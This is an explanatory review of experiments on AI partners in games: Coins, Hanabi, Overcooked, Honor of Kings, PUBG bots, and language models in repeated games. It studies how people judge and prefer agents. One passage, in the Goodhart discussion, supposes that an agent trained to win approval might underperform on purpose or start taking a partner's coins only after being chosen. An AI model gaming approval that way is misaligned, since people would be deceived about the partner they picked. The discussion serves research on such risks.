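In Coins, two players move around a small grid where coins of two colours appear at random. Each player has one of the colours. A player earns a point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses two points.

Each player gains by taking every coin within reach. If both do this, about half the coins they take will be the other player's colour. Each of those lowers the pair's combined score by a point, while each coin of a player's own colour raises it by a point, so together they earn roughly nothing. If both take only their own colour, every coin adds a point.

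McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022), in *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, trained agents for this game by self-play and varied how much each one counted its partner's reward. Each agent maximised

own reward × cos θ + partner's reward × sin θ,

where the angle θ sets the balance. At 0° the agent counts only its own reward, and at 45° it counts both equally. The table shows what a single coin is worth to the agent at different angles.

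| θ | Coin of the agent's colour | Coin of the partner's colour |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 |
| 20° | 0.94 | 0.26 |
| 30° | 0.87 | −0.13 |
| 45° | 0.71 | −0.71 |

Above about 27°, the agent does better by leaving its partner's coins alone. Dividing the formula by cos θ gives the weighted sum from the A/B game, the agent's own reward plus tan θ times the partner's, where tan θ is the weight *w*. The threshold of 27° corresponds to a *w* of one half, and 45° to a *w* of 1.

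McKee and colleagues used only two settings, 0° for selfish agents and 45° for prosocial ones. The selfish agents quickly learned to collect coins but never learned to leave their partner's coins alone, and their combined score stayed near zero. The prosocial agents learned more slowly and collected fewer coins, but they avoided coins of the wrong colour and their combined score rose. Unlike Diplodocus and Cicero, the prosocial agents had an objective that took their partner's interests into account, though only in the form of points.

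The researchers also made a clumsy version of each agent by replacing about half of its moves with random ones. This gave them four partners that differed in intentions and skill.

### Warmth and competence

Psychologists have found that people quickly judge strangers on warmth (whether the stranger's aims fit with their own) and competence (whether the stranger can achieve those aims). McKee and colleagues measured these impressions by asking participants to rate each partner on five-point scales. They combined the ratings for "warm" and "well-intentioned" into a warmth score, and those for "competent" and "intelligent" into a competence score.

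In the first study, 101 people recruited online played 12 one-minute rounds and earned 10 cents per point. They rated their partner after each round, and after every second round they said which of the last two partners they preferred. Prosocial agents averaged 2.5 out of 4 for warmth and selfish agents averaged 0.75, so people could infer much about an agent's objective from its moves alone. One participant wrote of a selfish agent, "I felt anger and hatred towards this green character." Some who had taken coins from prosocial agents said they felt guilty.

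The researchers then compared how well different kinds of information predicted people's preferences. The table shows roughly how much of the variation each kind accounted for in each of their three studies, which had 501 participants in total. The third study used a different measure of fit, so the percentages are best compared within a row.

| Study | Which agents people met | People's own scores | Warmth and competence ratings |
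|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Stated preference | 36% | 36% | 44% |
| 2. Stated preference, new payoffs | 40% | 21% | 50% |
| 3. Choice to play on or play alone | 19% | 10% | 24% |

In every study, people's impressions of their partners best predicted which partners they preferred. With ratings and scores in the same model, both still helped predict preferences, but warmth had the larger effect. The screen showed the latest coins players had picked up but no running totals, so people had to guess how many points each partner was making them lose. Scores might have mattered more if people could have seen them.

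In the first two studies, among partners who seemed equally warm, people unexpectedly preferred those who seemed less competent. One likely reason is that a skilful selfish agent takes more of a person's coins than a clumsy one does, and people did prefer the clumsy one. This may not fully explain the effect, because it persisted under the new payoffs, where a skilful prosocial partner earns points for the person. McKee and colleagues left the question open.

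### Playing on or playing alone

The new payoffs added two points to every outcome:

| Coin taken | Original payoffs (taker, other player) | New payoffs (taker, other player) |
|---|---|---|
| Taker's own colour | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
| Other player's colour | 1, −2 | 3, 0 |

The researchers made this change because people react more strongly to losses than to gains of the same size. The change also gives people a reason to want a partner. Under the original payoffs, the best a partner can do for a person is leave their coins alone, but under the new ones, the person earns two points whenever the partner collects a coin of the partner's own colour.

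In the third study, 301 people each played one round with one of the four agents and rated it. They then learned of another round, which they could play with the same agent or alone. Each additional point of perceived warmth roughly doubled the odds that they would choose to play with the agent again. Perceived competence made no clear difference.

A participant's choice to play the next round with an agent or alone is stronger evidence of preference than a rating. Participants can call an agent likable to please the researchers, but if they choose to keep playing with it, their pay depends on how the next round goes. The option to play alone also shows whether people want the agent at all, which a choice between two agents can't show. Oudah and colleagues had asked people whether they would play with the same partner again, but here participants actually decide whether to do so, much as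 people decide whether to use an AI system.

The stakes were still low, at two cents a point. People also rated the agent just before they chose, and someone who has just rated a partner as cold may feel inconsistent asking for another round with it.

In Coins, people also have a financial reason to dislike a selfish partner. To find out whether their preferences go beyond money, researchers need a game in which a partner can't gain at the player's expense.

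### Hanabi

In Hanabi, players work together to stack cards of five colours in order from 1 to 5, but each sees the partner's cards and not their own. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or uses one of a limited supply of hints to point out every card of one colour or number in the partner's hand. The team scores a point for each card it stacks, up to 25, and the game ends early after three misplayed cards.

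Hanabi is a common-payoff game, so the partners have no conflict of interest. If someone prefers one partner to another that scores just as well, the reason must be how it plays.

Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, compared two agents. SmartBot follows hand-written rules, including conventions common among human players. Other-Play learned through training designed to avoid the private conventions that self-play tends to produce. In earlier tests, both agents averaged at least 23 points when playing with copies of themselves. Other-Play also had the best published scores with unfamiliar partners, so the researchers expected people to do better with it and prefer it.

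Twenty-nine people played three games with each agent without knowing which was which. Scores did not differ significantly, but people clearly preferred SmartBot. They also trusted it more, found it more reliable and thought it was the better player. They favoured SmartBot on every question except which agent demanded more mental effort, where they were split.

Three participants reached 24 points in at least one game with Other-Play, yet all three expressed the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. Their totals over three games were 57, 68 and 70 with Other-Play, compared with 28, 48 and 35 with SmartBot.

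A study of 29 people could easily miss a real difference in average score, so it does not show that the agents were equally good. Of the five people whose total scores differed most between the agents, four scored higher with Other-Play. If people do score higher on average with Other-Play, their preference for SmartBot is even more striking.

People's complaints were often about hints. One said, "I gave him information and he just throws it away." Other-Play's training assumes a partner trained for the same purpose, whereas human players often agree on conventions before a game and discuss them afterwards. Some versions of Other-Play use a colour hint to tell the partner to discard their fifth card, which a person would be unlikely to guess.

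The 19 participants who considered themselves experienced rated Other-Play much lower than the 10 novices did, while the two groups gave SmartBot similar ratings. The experienced players probably had firmer expectations of what a hint should mean, so they noticed more often when Other-Play's hints didn't fit.

### A larger Hanabi study

The 2021 study tested only one learned agent, so it could not show that people dislike learned agents in general. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) tested eight agents with 241 people, each of whom played with two agents. People gave some of the highest teamwork ratings to learned agents trained by off-belief learning. The simplest of these bases its moves only on the facts of the game, without reading hidden meanings into its partner's actions. Each more advanced version assumes that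 its partner plays like the version before it. This makes the agents less likely to develop private codes, which may be why people found them easier to work with.

This time, people rated SmartBot and Other-Play similarly. The mix of participants may explain the change. In 2021, experts made up about two-thirds of the participants and accounted for most of the gap, but only 93 of the 241 people in the new study were proficient or expert players.

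The team's score correlated only weakly (0.35) with how people rated their partner. The correlation fell to 0.20 when the researchers left out an agent that moved at random, so the score then accounted for only about 4 per cent of the variation in ratings.

Obvious mistakes seemed to matter more. Participants could press a button whenever a partner's move looked questionable. In 43 per cent of the cases where they pressed it after the agent had played a card, the agent already had enough information to tell that the card was unplayable. Such plays made up only about 1 per cent of moves in games between programs. The study estimates that each one-percentage-point increase in how often an agent discards a card known to be playable is associated with a drop of nine points on the 35-point teamwork scale. But no agent except the random one made this mistake in more than about 0.5 per cent of its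 moves, so the estimate goes well beyond the data.

Siu and colleagues also report that several measures from games between programs, such as how varied an agent's moves are, predicted people's ratings better than their scores did. But each agent has only one value on each measure, so although the study had 241 people, there are only eight values to compare. The off-belief agents differ from the others in many ways, so any measure that separates them from the rest will appear to predict what people like.

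In the study, Other-Play and a similar agent, Any-Play, scored best with unfamiliar programs, but people scored lower with them than with the off-belief agents and also rated them lower. Testing agents only with other programs may therefore not show how well they work with people.

### Partners that leave room for people

Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, tested whether people would give up some performance for a more considerate partner. A person and an agent chased moving targets worth different numbers of points. They aimed for the highest possible team score, but the screen also showed how much each had contributed. Each of the 287 participants played with two of five agents, all based on the same planning program, and chose the one they preferred. They did this once with up to five targets on the screen and once with up to 15.

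| Agent | How it treats the person | Chosen with few targets | Chosen with many targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | Ignores what the person is chasing | 20% | 23% |
| Omit | Leaves the person's targets alone | 65% | 62% |
| Divide | Also stays in the other half of the area | 49% | 68% |
| Delay | Leaves the person's targets alone and pauses between its own | 50% | 54% |
| Bottom-Feeder | Leaves the person's targets alone and goes for low-value ones | 67% | 44% |

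When there were few targets, teams with the Ignorant agent scored highest, but that agent was by far the least popular. Teams with Omit scored only slightly lower, and with many targets they scored at least as well as teams with Ignorant. A partner could therefore be much more considerate with little or no loss in the team's score.

The gap between the two players' scores predicted people's choices much better than the size of each score did. People preferred agents whose contribution was close to their own, and they minded falling behind the agent more than getting ahead of it. This fits the inequality-aversion formula from the A/B game. People still wanted to make a meaningful contribution, so a shared goal does not remove every source of rivalry.

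In other recent studies, people tended to prefer the partners that scored higher. In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026), 66 people played with three agents. The highest-scoring agent averaged 476 points, compared with 370 and 356 for the others, and 48 of the players ranked it first. *Controllable Complementarity* (2025) compared two partners in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. In all but one of the kitchens, people scored more with one of the partners and also preferred it.

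These results are consistent with the Hanabi findings. People easily notice a large difference in score, and an agent that coordinates well enough to produce one is probably also less frustrating to play with. The newer studies therefore support a narrower claim than the 2021 experiment suggested. People often like the partner that scores best, and they don't reject agents just for being learned, but a high score doesn't make up for a partner that ignores them or gets in their way.

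### Short acquaintance and the appearance of warmth

Ratings can reflect the result of a game as well as the partner's behaviour. In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025), people who won with an AI teammate rated the team's cohesion at 2.82 out of 6, while those who lost or drew rated it at 1.94. Ratings may also predict preferences partly because someone who has just agreed that "the bot and I were a team" has almost stated a preference. In the target game, questionnaire answers predicted people's choices more than 80 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent for scores and other records of play.

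In all these studies, people spent only a short time with each partner. In the 2021 Hanabi study, people scored about five points more per game in their second set of three games than in their first, so they were still learning. With more time, they might have worked out what Other-Play's hints meant, or grown tired of SmartBot.

*Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth et al., 2026) offers a separate questionnaire for each of these two stages. One measures how cooperative a partner seems during a single task, and the other the feeling of being a team, which can grow over repeated tasks. In three studies with 409 people, both questionnaires distinguished better partners from worse ones. The second also covers the person's own contribution, which seems important judging by the target game.

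Training agents to be preferred would create a further problem. McKee and colleagues suggest that preferences could serve as a training objective, but they also cite Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. In their experiments, perceived warmth was a good indicator of how much weight an agent gave to its partner's reward, but none of the agents had been rewarded for seeming warm.

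In the first two studies, people rated agents that made random moves as slightly warmer than steady ones, although the randomness didn't make the agents care more about their partners. An agent trained to win approval might learn to make mistakes on purpose. It might also start taking a person's coins only after they had agreed to keep playing. A study with one round and one choice would not reveal this, so researchers would need to let people choose again after several more rounds and check whether the agent's behavior changed after it was chosen.

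## Overcooked and online battle games: serving goals other than winning

Partners who share a score may still want different things. Researchers study cooperation with a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks in a small kitchen put three ingredients in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, pick it up with a dish and deliver it. Both cooks earn the same points, so the rules make it a common-payoff game. But a person may enjoy one task, dislike another or stick to a habit, and the score doesn't measure any of this. In online battle games, besides winning, players want to stand out, take part and survive for more than a minute.

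Carroll and colleagues introduced this version of Overcooked in 2019. They recorded people playing together, trained a model to imitate them, and then trained an agent with that model as its partner. The agent generally scored better with people than agents trained by self-play did.

In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to cooperate with people without using recordings of human play. They ran self-play many times from different random starts and kept early, half-trained and finished versions of each agent, which gave them partners with different conventions and skill levels. They then trained a final agent with these partners. It scored higher with people than agents trained by self-play or with a cloned model of human play, and people preferred it.

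All the partners in that collection wanted only the game's points. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, use a kitchen called Distant Tomato to show why this is a problem. Onion soup and tomato soup both earn 20 points. Tomato soup cooks faster, but the tomatoes are so far away that onion soup is the better choice. When the researchers used the 2021 method in this kitchen, every partner in the collection settled on onions, so the final agent never learned to work with anyone who used tomatoes. If a person put tomatoes in a pot, the agent added onions, and a mixed soup earns nothing.

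### Training with invented preferences

Yu and colleagues' method, Hidden-Utility Self-Play, gives each training partner an invented set of preferences. The partner tries to maximise

hidden reward = *w*₁ × *n*₁ + *w*₂ × *n*₂ + …,

where each *n* is the number of times a certain event happens, such as picking up a tomato or plating a soup, and each *w* is a random weight. The agent never sees the weights. They turn a game with a shared score into a mixed-motive one, because the partner may now want things that cost the team points.

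The table shows some of the weights the researchers allowed in Distant Tomato and an invented draw that produces a person who insists on tomatoes.

| Event | Possible weights | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up an onion | −5, 0, 5 | 0 |
| Pick up a tomato | 0, 10, 20 | 10 |
| Put an onion in a pot | −10, 0, 10 | −10 |
| Put a tomato in a pot | −10, 0, 10 | 10 |
| Pick up a soup | −5, 0, 5 | 0 |
| Deliver a soup | −10, 0 | 0 |
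| Each point the order earns | 0, 1 | 1 |

If this partner makes a tomato soup alone, it gets 30 for picking up three tomatoes, 30 for putting them in the pot and 20 for the order, a total of 80. An onion soup gives it −30 + 20 = −10, so it will walk across the kitchen for tomatoes even though the game's score gives it no reason to.

Including four weights that the table leaves out, there are about 35,000 possible combinations. The researchers drew 36 of these for each kitchen. For each one, they trained two players together, one to maximise the hidden reward and the other to maximise the game's points, and kept the first as a partner. Some of these partners were very odd, because a combination could give a partner 10 points for ruining a soup, for example, or make it avoid deliveries.

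Different weights often lead to the same behaviour, so Yu and colleagues chose a varied set of 18 partners. They counted how often each partner caused each event, divided the counts by the highest count for that event so that common events would not dominate, and added up the differences between partners. Suppose three partners put 12, 10 and 0 tomatoes in pots per game. The first two differ by 0.17 on this event, and the first and third by 1. The researchers started with a random partner and repeatedly added whichever one increased the total difference most.

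In the most complex of the three onion-only kitchens, the final agent averaged about 107 points with cloned human models when the researchers dropped the near-duplicate partners, and about 84 when they kept all 36 partners.

They also added 18 partners that played for the game's points, so that the agent would still learn to work with people who wanted a high score. They then trained one agent with partners drawn at random from all 36. The agent has a memory of the game so far, which lets it work out what kind of partner it has. When it plays with the tomato lover, adding an onion to the pot wastes the soup, while adding a tomato helps earn 20 points. After enough games, it learns to add tomatoes when its partner does.

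The researchers tested this with a simple program that only put tomatoes in pots, leaving the agent to plate and deliver the soups. The hidden-utility agent averaged 278 points, or about 14 soups. Three agents whose training partners had all played for points each averaged between 16 and 23 points, or about one soup.

This agent models its partner but still maximises only the game's points, so *w* is zero, as it was for Cicero. It goes along with the tomato lover because resisting would waste soup. If a partner enjoyed covering the counters with onions, the agent would learn to score as well as possible despite the onions.

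Yu and colleagues prove that for any fixed way of playing, some hidden reward exists that would lead a partner to play that way. This makes the method very flexible, but a hidden reward can describe a partner's mistakes as easily as their preferences. For example, a beginner who keeps putting onions in the wrong pot looks like someone who prefers that pot. The proof does not cover people who change their strategy in response to the agent, and the rewards used in training are limited to events that the researchers listed.

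### Sixty people in five kitchens

Yu and colleagues recruited 60 volunteers, more than 90 per cent of whom had never played Overcooked, and assigned 12 to each of five kitchens. Each person tried four agents: the hidden-utility agent, one trained by the 2021 method and two trained by variants of it that encourage more varied partners. The researchers slowed all the agents down because people in earlier tests had disliked playing with partners that were so fast they left people little to contribute.

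In the first stage, people played freely for as long as they liked and ranked the agents by how helpful they were. The hidden-utility agent ranked first in every kitchen except Coordination Ring, a narrow loop in which players often block each other. People ranked one of the variants higher there, although they reported that only the hidden-utility agent made way for them.

In the second stage, they played 24 games and tried to score as many points as possible.

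| Kitchen | Hidden-utility agent | Other three agents |
|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 327 | 324–330 |
| Coordination Ring | 187 | 181–188 |
| Counter Circuit | 157 | 109–136 |
| Distant Tomato | 319 | 322–336 |
| Many Orders | 383 | 317–324 |

The hidden-utility agent did clearly better in two kitchens. In Counter Circuit, it was better at passing onions across the middle counter, which saves a long walk. In Many Orders, it often collected soup from a pot between the two players that the other agents tended to ignore.

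In Distant Tomato, the kitchen that motivated the method, the agent had the lowest average score, though scores varied so much between games that the difference may be chance. It still behaved as intended. An average of 1.4 times per game, it correctly added tomatoes to a pot that already contained tomatoes, which the other agents never did, and it ruined fewer soups. But people who were trying to score well had good reason to switch to onions, which every agent could handle. An agent that accepts tomatoes may also make it easier for a person to keep cooking tomato soup, which is slower. If so, going along with the person's preference lowered the team's score by a few points. People still commonly described this agent as the best partner in that kitchen.

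These results show that the method generalises to new partners. The researchers trained a separate agent for each kitchen, so the results don't show whether the method also generalises to new kitchens.

### Honor of Kings: rewarding only the improvement

Honor of Kings is an online game in which two teams of five fight to destroy the crystal in each other's base. Each player controls one hero. In *Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2024) wanted to make an agent called Wukong a better teammate. Wukong had been trained to win and could easily beat very good players.

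The researchers first asked 30 experienced players to vote for up to five goals each. A high MVP ("most valuable player") score, which rates a player's individual performance, received the most votes, ahead of winning. The top five also included three other personal goals: taking part in team fights, achieving highlights such as killing several opponents in quick succession, and collecting resources.

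The obvious next step was to reward the agent both for winning and for what its human teammate achieved on these goals. In simulated games, the resulting agent followed its teammate around for the whole match, and the team's win rate fell sharply. Gao and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of assigning credit. A good player wins fights and collects resources whatever the agent does, so an agent that is merely nearby may be rewarded for things it had no part in.

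Their solution, which they call Reinforcement Learning from Human Gain, has two stages. The researchers first have the original Wukong play alongside a model cloned from human games, and train a network to estimate how well the human will do on the four goals from any position. This is the baseline, the amount the person would be expected to achieve anyway. Then they train the agent further, and calculate the gain from each of its actions:

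gain = what the person achieves − baseline.

A second network learns the typical gain from helpful actions, and the agent's reward for an action depends on how far that action's gain is above or below the typical gain. In the invented example below, the baseline is 3 points and the typical gain from a helpful action is 2.

| Agent's action | Person achieves | Gain | Compared with typical helpful gain |
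|---|---|---|---|
| Joins the person in a fight | 6 | 3 | +1 |
| Fights elsewhere | 3 | 0 | −2 |
| Takes a monster the person was hunting | 2 | −1 | −3 |

The agent gets no credit for the 3 points that the person would have earned without its help. The researchers multiply the last column by 2 and add it to the action's effect on the agent's original objective. If joining the fight slightly lowers the chance of winning, reducing the original objective by 0.5, the total is 2 × 1 − 0.5 = 1.5, so the agent learns to join.

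Subtracting the same baseline from every action doesn't change their order, as the table shows, so in principle the method favours the same actions as adding up the rewards. It helps in practice because training consists of many noisy games, and the comparison shows more clearly which of the agent's own actions made a difference.

The researchers spent half of the second stage on teams of only agents, to keep the agent from forgetting how to win. They also gave the agent a summary of its teammate's recent behaviour so it could adjust to different people.

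Like the prosocial agents in Coins, this agent has an objective that takes others' interests into account, and the multiplier of 2 works much like *w* in the A/B game. But the objective in Coins counted only points, whereas here the researchers asked players what they cared about.

### Better personal results and slightly fewer wins

The 30 players, half from the top 1 per cent and half from the top 30 per cent, then compared the new agent with the original. Each played 20 matches with four agents as teammates, without knowing which type they had, and rated them after each match.

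| | Top 1%, Wukong | Top 1%, new agent | Top 30%, Wukong | Top 30%, new agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches won | 52% | 46.7% | 34% | 30% |
| MVP score | 8.86 | 10.28 | 7.44 | 9.10 |
| Highlights per match | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| Share of team fights joined | 46% | 58% | 41% | 59% |
| Resources collected | 5.3 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 5.8 |
| Overall rating out of 5 | 3.06 | 4.19 | 2.65 | 3.95 |

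Both groups did better on all four personal goals with the new agent. The less skilled players who used it even did better on each goal than top players paired with Wukong. But the new agent did not make their team more likely to win, and they won only 30 per cent of their matches, compared with 52 per cent for the top players.

Serving the person's goals probably led to fewer wins. If the matches were split evenly, the difference is about 14 fewer wins in 300 matches, which could easily be chance. But the win rate also fell slightly in the simulations, where each agent played 10,000 games. Giving the personal goals more weight improved results on them further and lowered the win rate more. When the weight was too high, the team lost so often that the MVP score fell as well.

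Players seemed to think the trade-off was worthwhile. A rating of 3 meant that playing with the agents was close to playing with human teammates. Wukong scored about 3 with the top players and lower with the others, while the new agent scored around 4 with both groups. One player wrote that the new agent "frequently helps me do what I want to do." Another complained that Wukong had left them "feeling isolated and undervalued."

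The instructions may have exaggerated this difference. All participants were told that their agent teammates would help them with their individual goals, which was true of the new agent but not of Wukong. People may be more annoyed by a teammate that ignores their goals if they expected help.

The less skilled players are a useful test of generalisation, because the agent helped them even though the human model used in training was much stronger, playing at the level of the top 1 per cent. But the researchers trained the agent as if all its human teammates had the same four goals, with the same weights, so someone who cared only about winning would also have received help with highlights.

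Gao and colleagues suggest a way to give players more control. The agent can estimate how well the match is going for the team and help with personal goals only when that estimate is above a threshold. In simulations, a higher threshold led to more wins but less help with personal goals. Players could set it high if they care mostly about winning, or low if they want highlights.

Every team in the experiment had only one person, with four agents to help. In one match, an agent let the person take a monster, whereas Wukong would have competed for it. If two people on the team had wanted the monster, the agent would have had to choose between them. Players on the same side all want to win, but they can't all be the most valuable player, so a helpful agent would need a way to be fair to its teammates.

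### PUBG: opponents that are easy to beat

In PUBG: Battlegrounds, a shooting game, players land on an island and fight until one player or team is left. Beginners often died within seconds. Liangfei Qiu, a professor at the University of Florida, told Digital Trends that new players had little reason to join "because they're always being defeated." In 2020, the developer began adding computer-controlled opponents, or bots, to ordinary matches. In an announcement quoted by Gamereactor, it said it hoped the bots would help people practice shooting, get more kills and survive longer. Players with higher ratings would meet fewer bots, and the game's new competitive Ranked mode would have none.

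Qiu studied the effects with Zhechao Yang and Qili Wang in *Interlopers or Catalysts?*, a paper in *Information Systems Research*. According to the University of Florida (2026), players spent about 50 per cent more time in the game after the bots arrived, and team play rose by 28 per cent. The researchers think that early success made people more confident, and that confident players are more willing to join friends because they expect to contribute.

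Designers set the bots' skill slightly below the average player's, and a matching rule decided who met them. The bots did not learn what any player wanted. In its announcement, the developer mentioned machine learning only as a later step to make the bots more like people. The paper's online appendices describe the bots as able to learn and adapt during play, but the study measured how people responded to the bots, not whether the bots adapted to anyone.

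The bots may also have been weaker than the university's description suggests. Their average kill distance in the game was 2.7 metres, and about 92.5 per cent of the players in the sample had a longer average before the bots arrived. Kill distance is an imperfect measure of skill, but by that measure the bots were well below average.

The study followed 3,798 players for 36 weeks from December 2019. It compared changes in play among people who had met bots with changes among people who had not. The headline figures probably come from its statistical models, which gave coefficients of roughly 0.5 for the logarithm of playing time and 0.28 for time spent with friends in several checks. The researchers acknowledge in the appendices that reading such coefficients as percentages is unreliable when many values are zero, as happens when people skip weeks. Another method gave increases of 78 per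 cent in matches played and 83 per cent in matches with friends. In absolute terms, people played about a quarter of a match more per week.

The bots arrived during the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, which complicates the comparison. The main models control for changes that affect all players in a given week. When the researchers replaced this control with a count of confirmed cases in the United States, the two coefficients fell to 0.28 and 0.16, still an increase but a much smaller one.

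Active players were also more likely to meet a bot. People could only meet their first bot in a week when they played, so part of the increase would appear even if bots had no effect. The share of matches played with friends rose most in that week, by about 33 percentage points. But it stayed 8 to 11 points higher over the next eight weeks, so the timing of the first meeting is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

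The researchers also checked whether bots made it easier to start or finish a match. Waiting times did not clearly change. Matches became shorter, but shorter matches can't explain why people spent more time playing in total.

### Who decides what players want

In Overcooked, the researchers listed events and invented preferences from the list, and the agent adjusted to what each person did. In Honor of Kings, players voted on the goals and the researchers set the weights. In PUBG, the developer decided that beginners needed easier opponents. TimesLIVE reported in *PUBG bots are meant to make the game more welcoming* (2020) that a widening gap in skill was driving new players away, which is good evidence of a problem, but the developer also had its own reason for wanting them to stay.

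Some players objected strongly to the bots in PUBG. According to Gamepressure's *PUBG Players Outraged by Introduction of Bots*, critics argued that easy computer opponents ruined the idea of the game, and some suspected the company of using them to hide a fall in player numbers. In TechRadar's *PUBG is dying*, a writer with thousands of hours of team play complained that bots made up about nine in ten opponents and were only "cannon fodder". That proportion is one player's impression, but some people do play for a tense contest with other people, and they lose something when bots replace human opponents, even if they win more often.

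More playing time does not show that the bots gave people what they wanted. A beginner who survives long enough to enjoy a match will play more, but so may someone chasing the feeling of an easy win. Playing time is a convenient measure of success for the company, which benefits from it directly, but asking players is a better way to learn what they wanted. The researchers did interview ten players, and several described matches with bots as relaxing or good for their confidence. But they chose people who had played at least ten matches with bots, which excluded anyone who disliked the bots and quit early.

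The effect on confidence may also depend on players not knowing whether they beat a person or a bot. They knew that some opponents were bots but usually couldn't tell which until they checked the records after a match. George Mason University's *Fake it until they make it* (2026) describes the approach as a solution "as long as the humans are none the wiser." Beating a disguised bot may satisfy a player who wants to feel capable, but a player who wants to become good enough to beat other people may get a false idea of their progress along with useful practice.

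The high MVP scores in Honor of Kings raise a similar question. Players knew that their teammates were agents and had been promised help, so they could judge how much a score meant. They still rated the helpful agent higher, which is better evidence that they got what they wanted than time spent playing. PUBG's developers could collect comparable evidence by labelling the bots during matches, or by letting people choose between matches with and without bots at their own skill level. If beginners kept choosing the bots after seeing how many of their kills were real players, that would be much stronger evidence that the bots were giving them what they wanted.

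## Language models as partners and rivals of people

The agents in Overcooked and Honor of Kings trained on the games they played. A language model, which learns to predict text by training on an enormous amount of writing, can play an unfamiliar game if someone describes the rules in a prompt. After each round, the software running the game adds the latest moves to the prompt, and the model responds with its next move.

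A language model may have learned from its training text that people take turns and resent broken promises. It can also discuss anything with its partner, whereas S# could only choose from 19 phrases. But it has no separate planner like Cicero's to work out what each move is worth. Its training ends before it plays, so it can adapt to a partner only through what the prompt contains.

### Older models held grudges and would not take turns

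In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025), Akata, Schulz and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and four other models from 2022 and 2023. The models played 1,224 ten-round games against each other. The researchers divided each player's score by the most it could have earned if both players had done what was best for that player. GPT-4 scored 0.99 in games where both players want the same outcome, 0.87 in the prisoner's dilemma and related games, and 0.80 in the family that includes the A/B game.

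GPT-4's good result in the prisoner's dilemma came from defecting. In this version, two cooperators earned 8 points each and two defectors earned 5 each, while a lone defector earned 10 and the other player nothing. The researchers paired GPT-4 with a simple program that defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. After the first round, GPT-4 defected every time. It earned 90 points and the program earned 10. If GPT-4 had cooperated in every round, it would have earned 72 and the program 82.

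Defecting can be defended in theory when both players know the number of rounds, as they did here. When the researchers told GPT-4 exactly what the program would do, it defected in all ten rounds, which is the most profitable reply. When they added a sentence to the prompt saying that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, GPT-4 began to cooperate again, which the other player's nine cooperative moves had not led it to do.

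In one version of the A/B game, a match paid 10 points to the player who preferred the matched option and 7 to the other. GPT-4 played this version with a program that alternated between the two options, starting with the one GPT-4 preferred. GPT-4 chose that option every time, so the two matched in half the rounds. GPT-4 averaged 5 points a round and the program averaged 3.5. If GPT-4 had alternated in step with the program, each would have averaged 8.5.

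GPT-4 could predict the program's moves but didn't use the predictions to choose its own. When Akata and colleagues asked it to predict the program's next move as well as choose its own, its predictions were right from the fifth round onwards. When it predicted moves in the same game without playing, they were right from the third round.

The researchers therefore asked the model to predict the other player's move first and then choose its own based on that prediction, a method they call social chain-of-thought prompting. This made GPT-4 better at coordinating, including with people, who also more often believed they were playing with a human.

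This prompt adds partner modelling but no concern for the partner. If GPT-4 predicts that the other player will pick the option worth fewer points to GPT-4, matching that choice earns it 7 points instead of none. In the prisoner's dilemma, a selfish player who expects cooperation still earns more in that round by defecting. Yet joint cooperation with people also rose, so the prompt may have done more than make GPT-4 predict the other player's choice.

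### Better reasoning and the response to a partner

More recent models don't necessarily cooperate more. Li and Shirado, in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), compared models with and without explicit reasoning in six games of cooperation and punishment. The reasoning models cooperated less and did less to enforce norms, and groups with more of them earned less in repeated play. The predict-first prompt asks a model to think about its partner, and asking it simply to reason is therefore no substitute.

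Models can also fail to respond to incentives that change people's behaviour. In the public goods game, people contribute about 12 tokens more in the last of ten rounds when players can punish each other. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that simulated players instead contributed 0.25 to 2.32 tokens less. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that none of five small open models matched people's cooperation rate, whether partners stayed together or changed. Both studies compared models with records of people's play, so they can't show how a person and a model adjust to each other.

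Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, appear to test this directly. They report that the best model needed 3.7 rounds to adjust when its opponent changed strategy, compared with 5.4 for people. They describe recruiting ten people online, but state in the paper's checklist that they used no human subjects. Their abstract and introduction also contradict each other on whether models or people adapt faster. Until someone explains these contradictions, the figures are not usable evidence about people.

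### One conversation before play

Anwar and Georgalos ran a much larger experiment at two British universities between March and June 2026. Their 234 participants played a prisoner's dilemma, 180 of them with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 54 with each other. In the instructions, the researchers truthfully told all participants whether their partner was an AI.

Each person played seven matches. After every round, there was an 80 per cent chance of another, so a match lasted five rounds on average and nobody knew which round would be the last. GPT-5.2 started each match with no memory of earlier ones, as a new partner would.

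Each player earned 30 points a round when both cooperated and 17 when both defected. When only one defected, the defector earned 37 and the other player nothing. Against a partner who cooperates until the first defection, cooperating throughout earns 30 × 5 = 150 points on average, and defecting throughout earns 37 + 17 × 4 = 105.

The difficulty is that the partner may intend to defect from the start. Suppose a person thinks the partner will cooperate until someone defects with probability *p*, and will otherwise always defect. The person can follow the same cooperative strategy or always defect:

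cooperative strategy = 150*p* + 68(1 − *p*)

always defect = 105*p* + 85(1 − *p*).

The cooperative strategy is better when *p* is above 17/62, or about 27 per cent. Cooperation therefore depends on people's expectations, which a conversation can change without changing the payoffs.

| Partner | Chat | People | Person cooperated | Both cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | None | 54 | 49% | 45% |
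| GPT-5.2 | Once, before each match | 72 | 84% | 81% |
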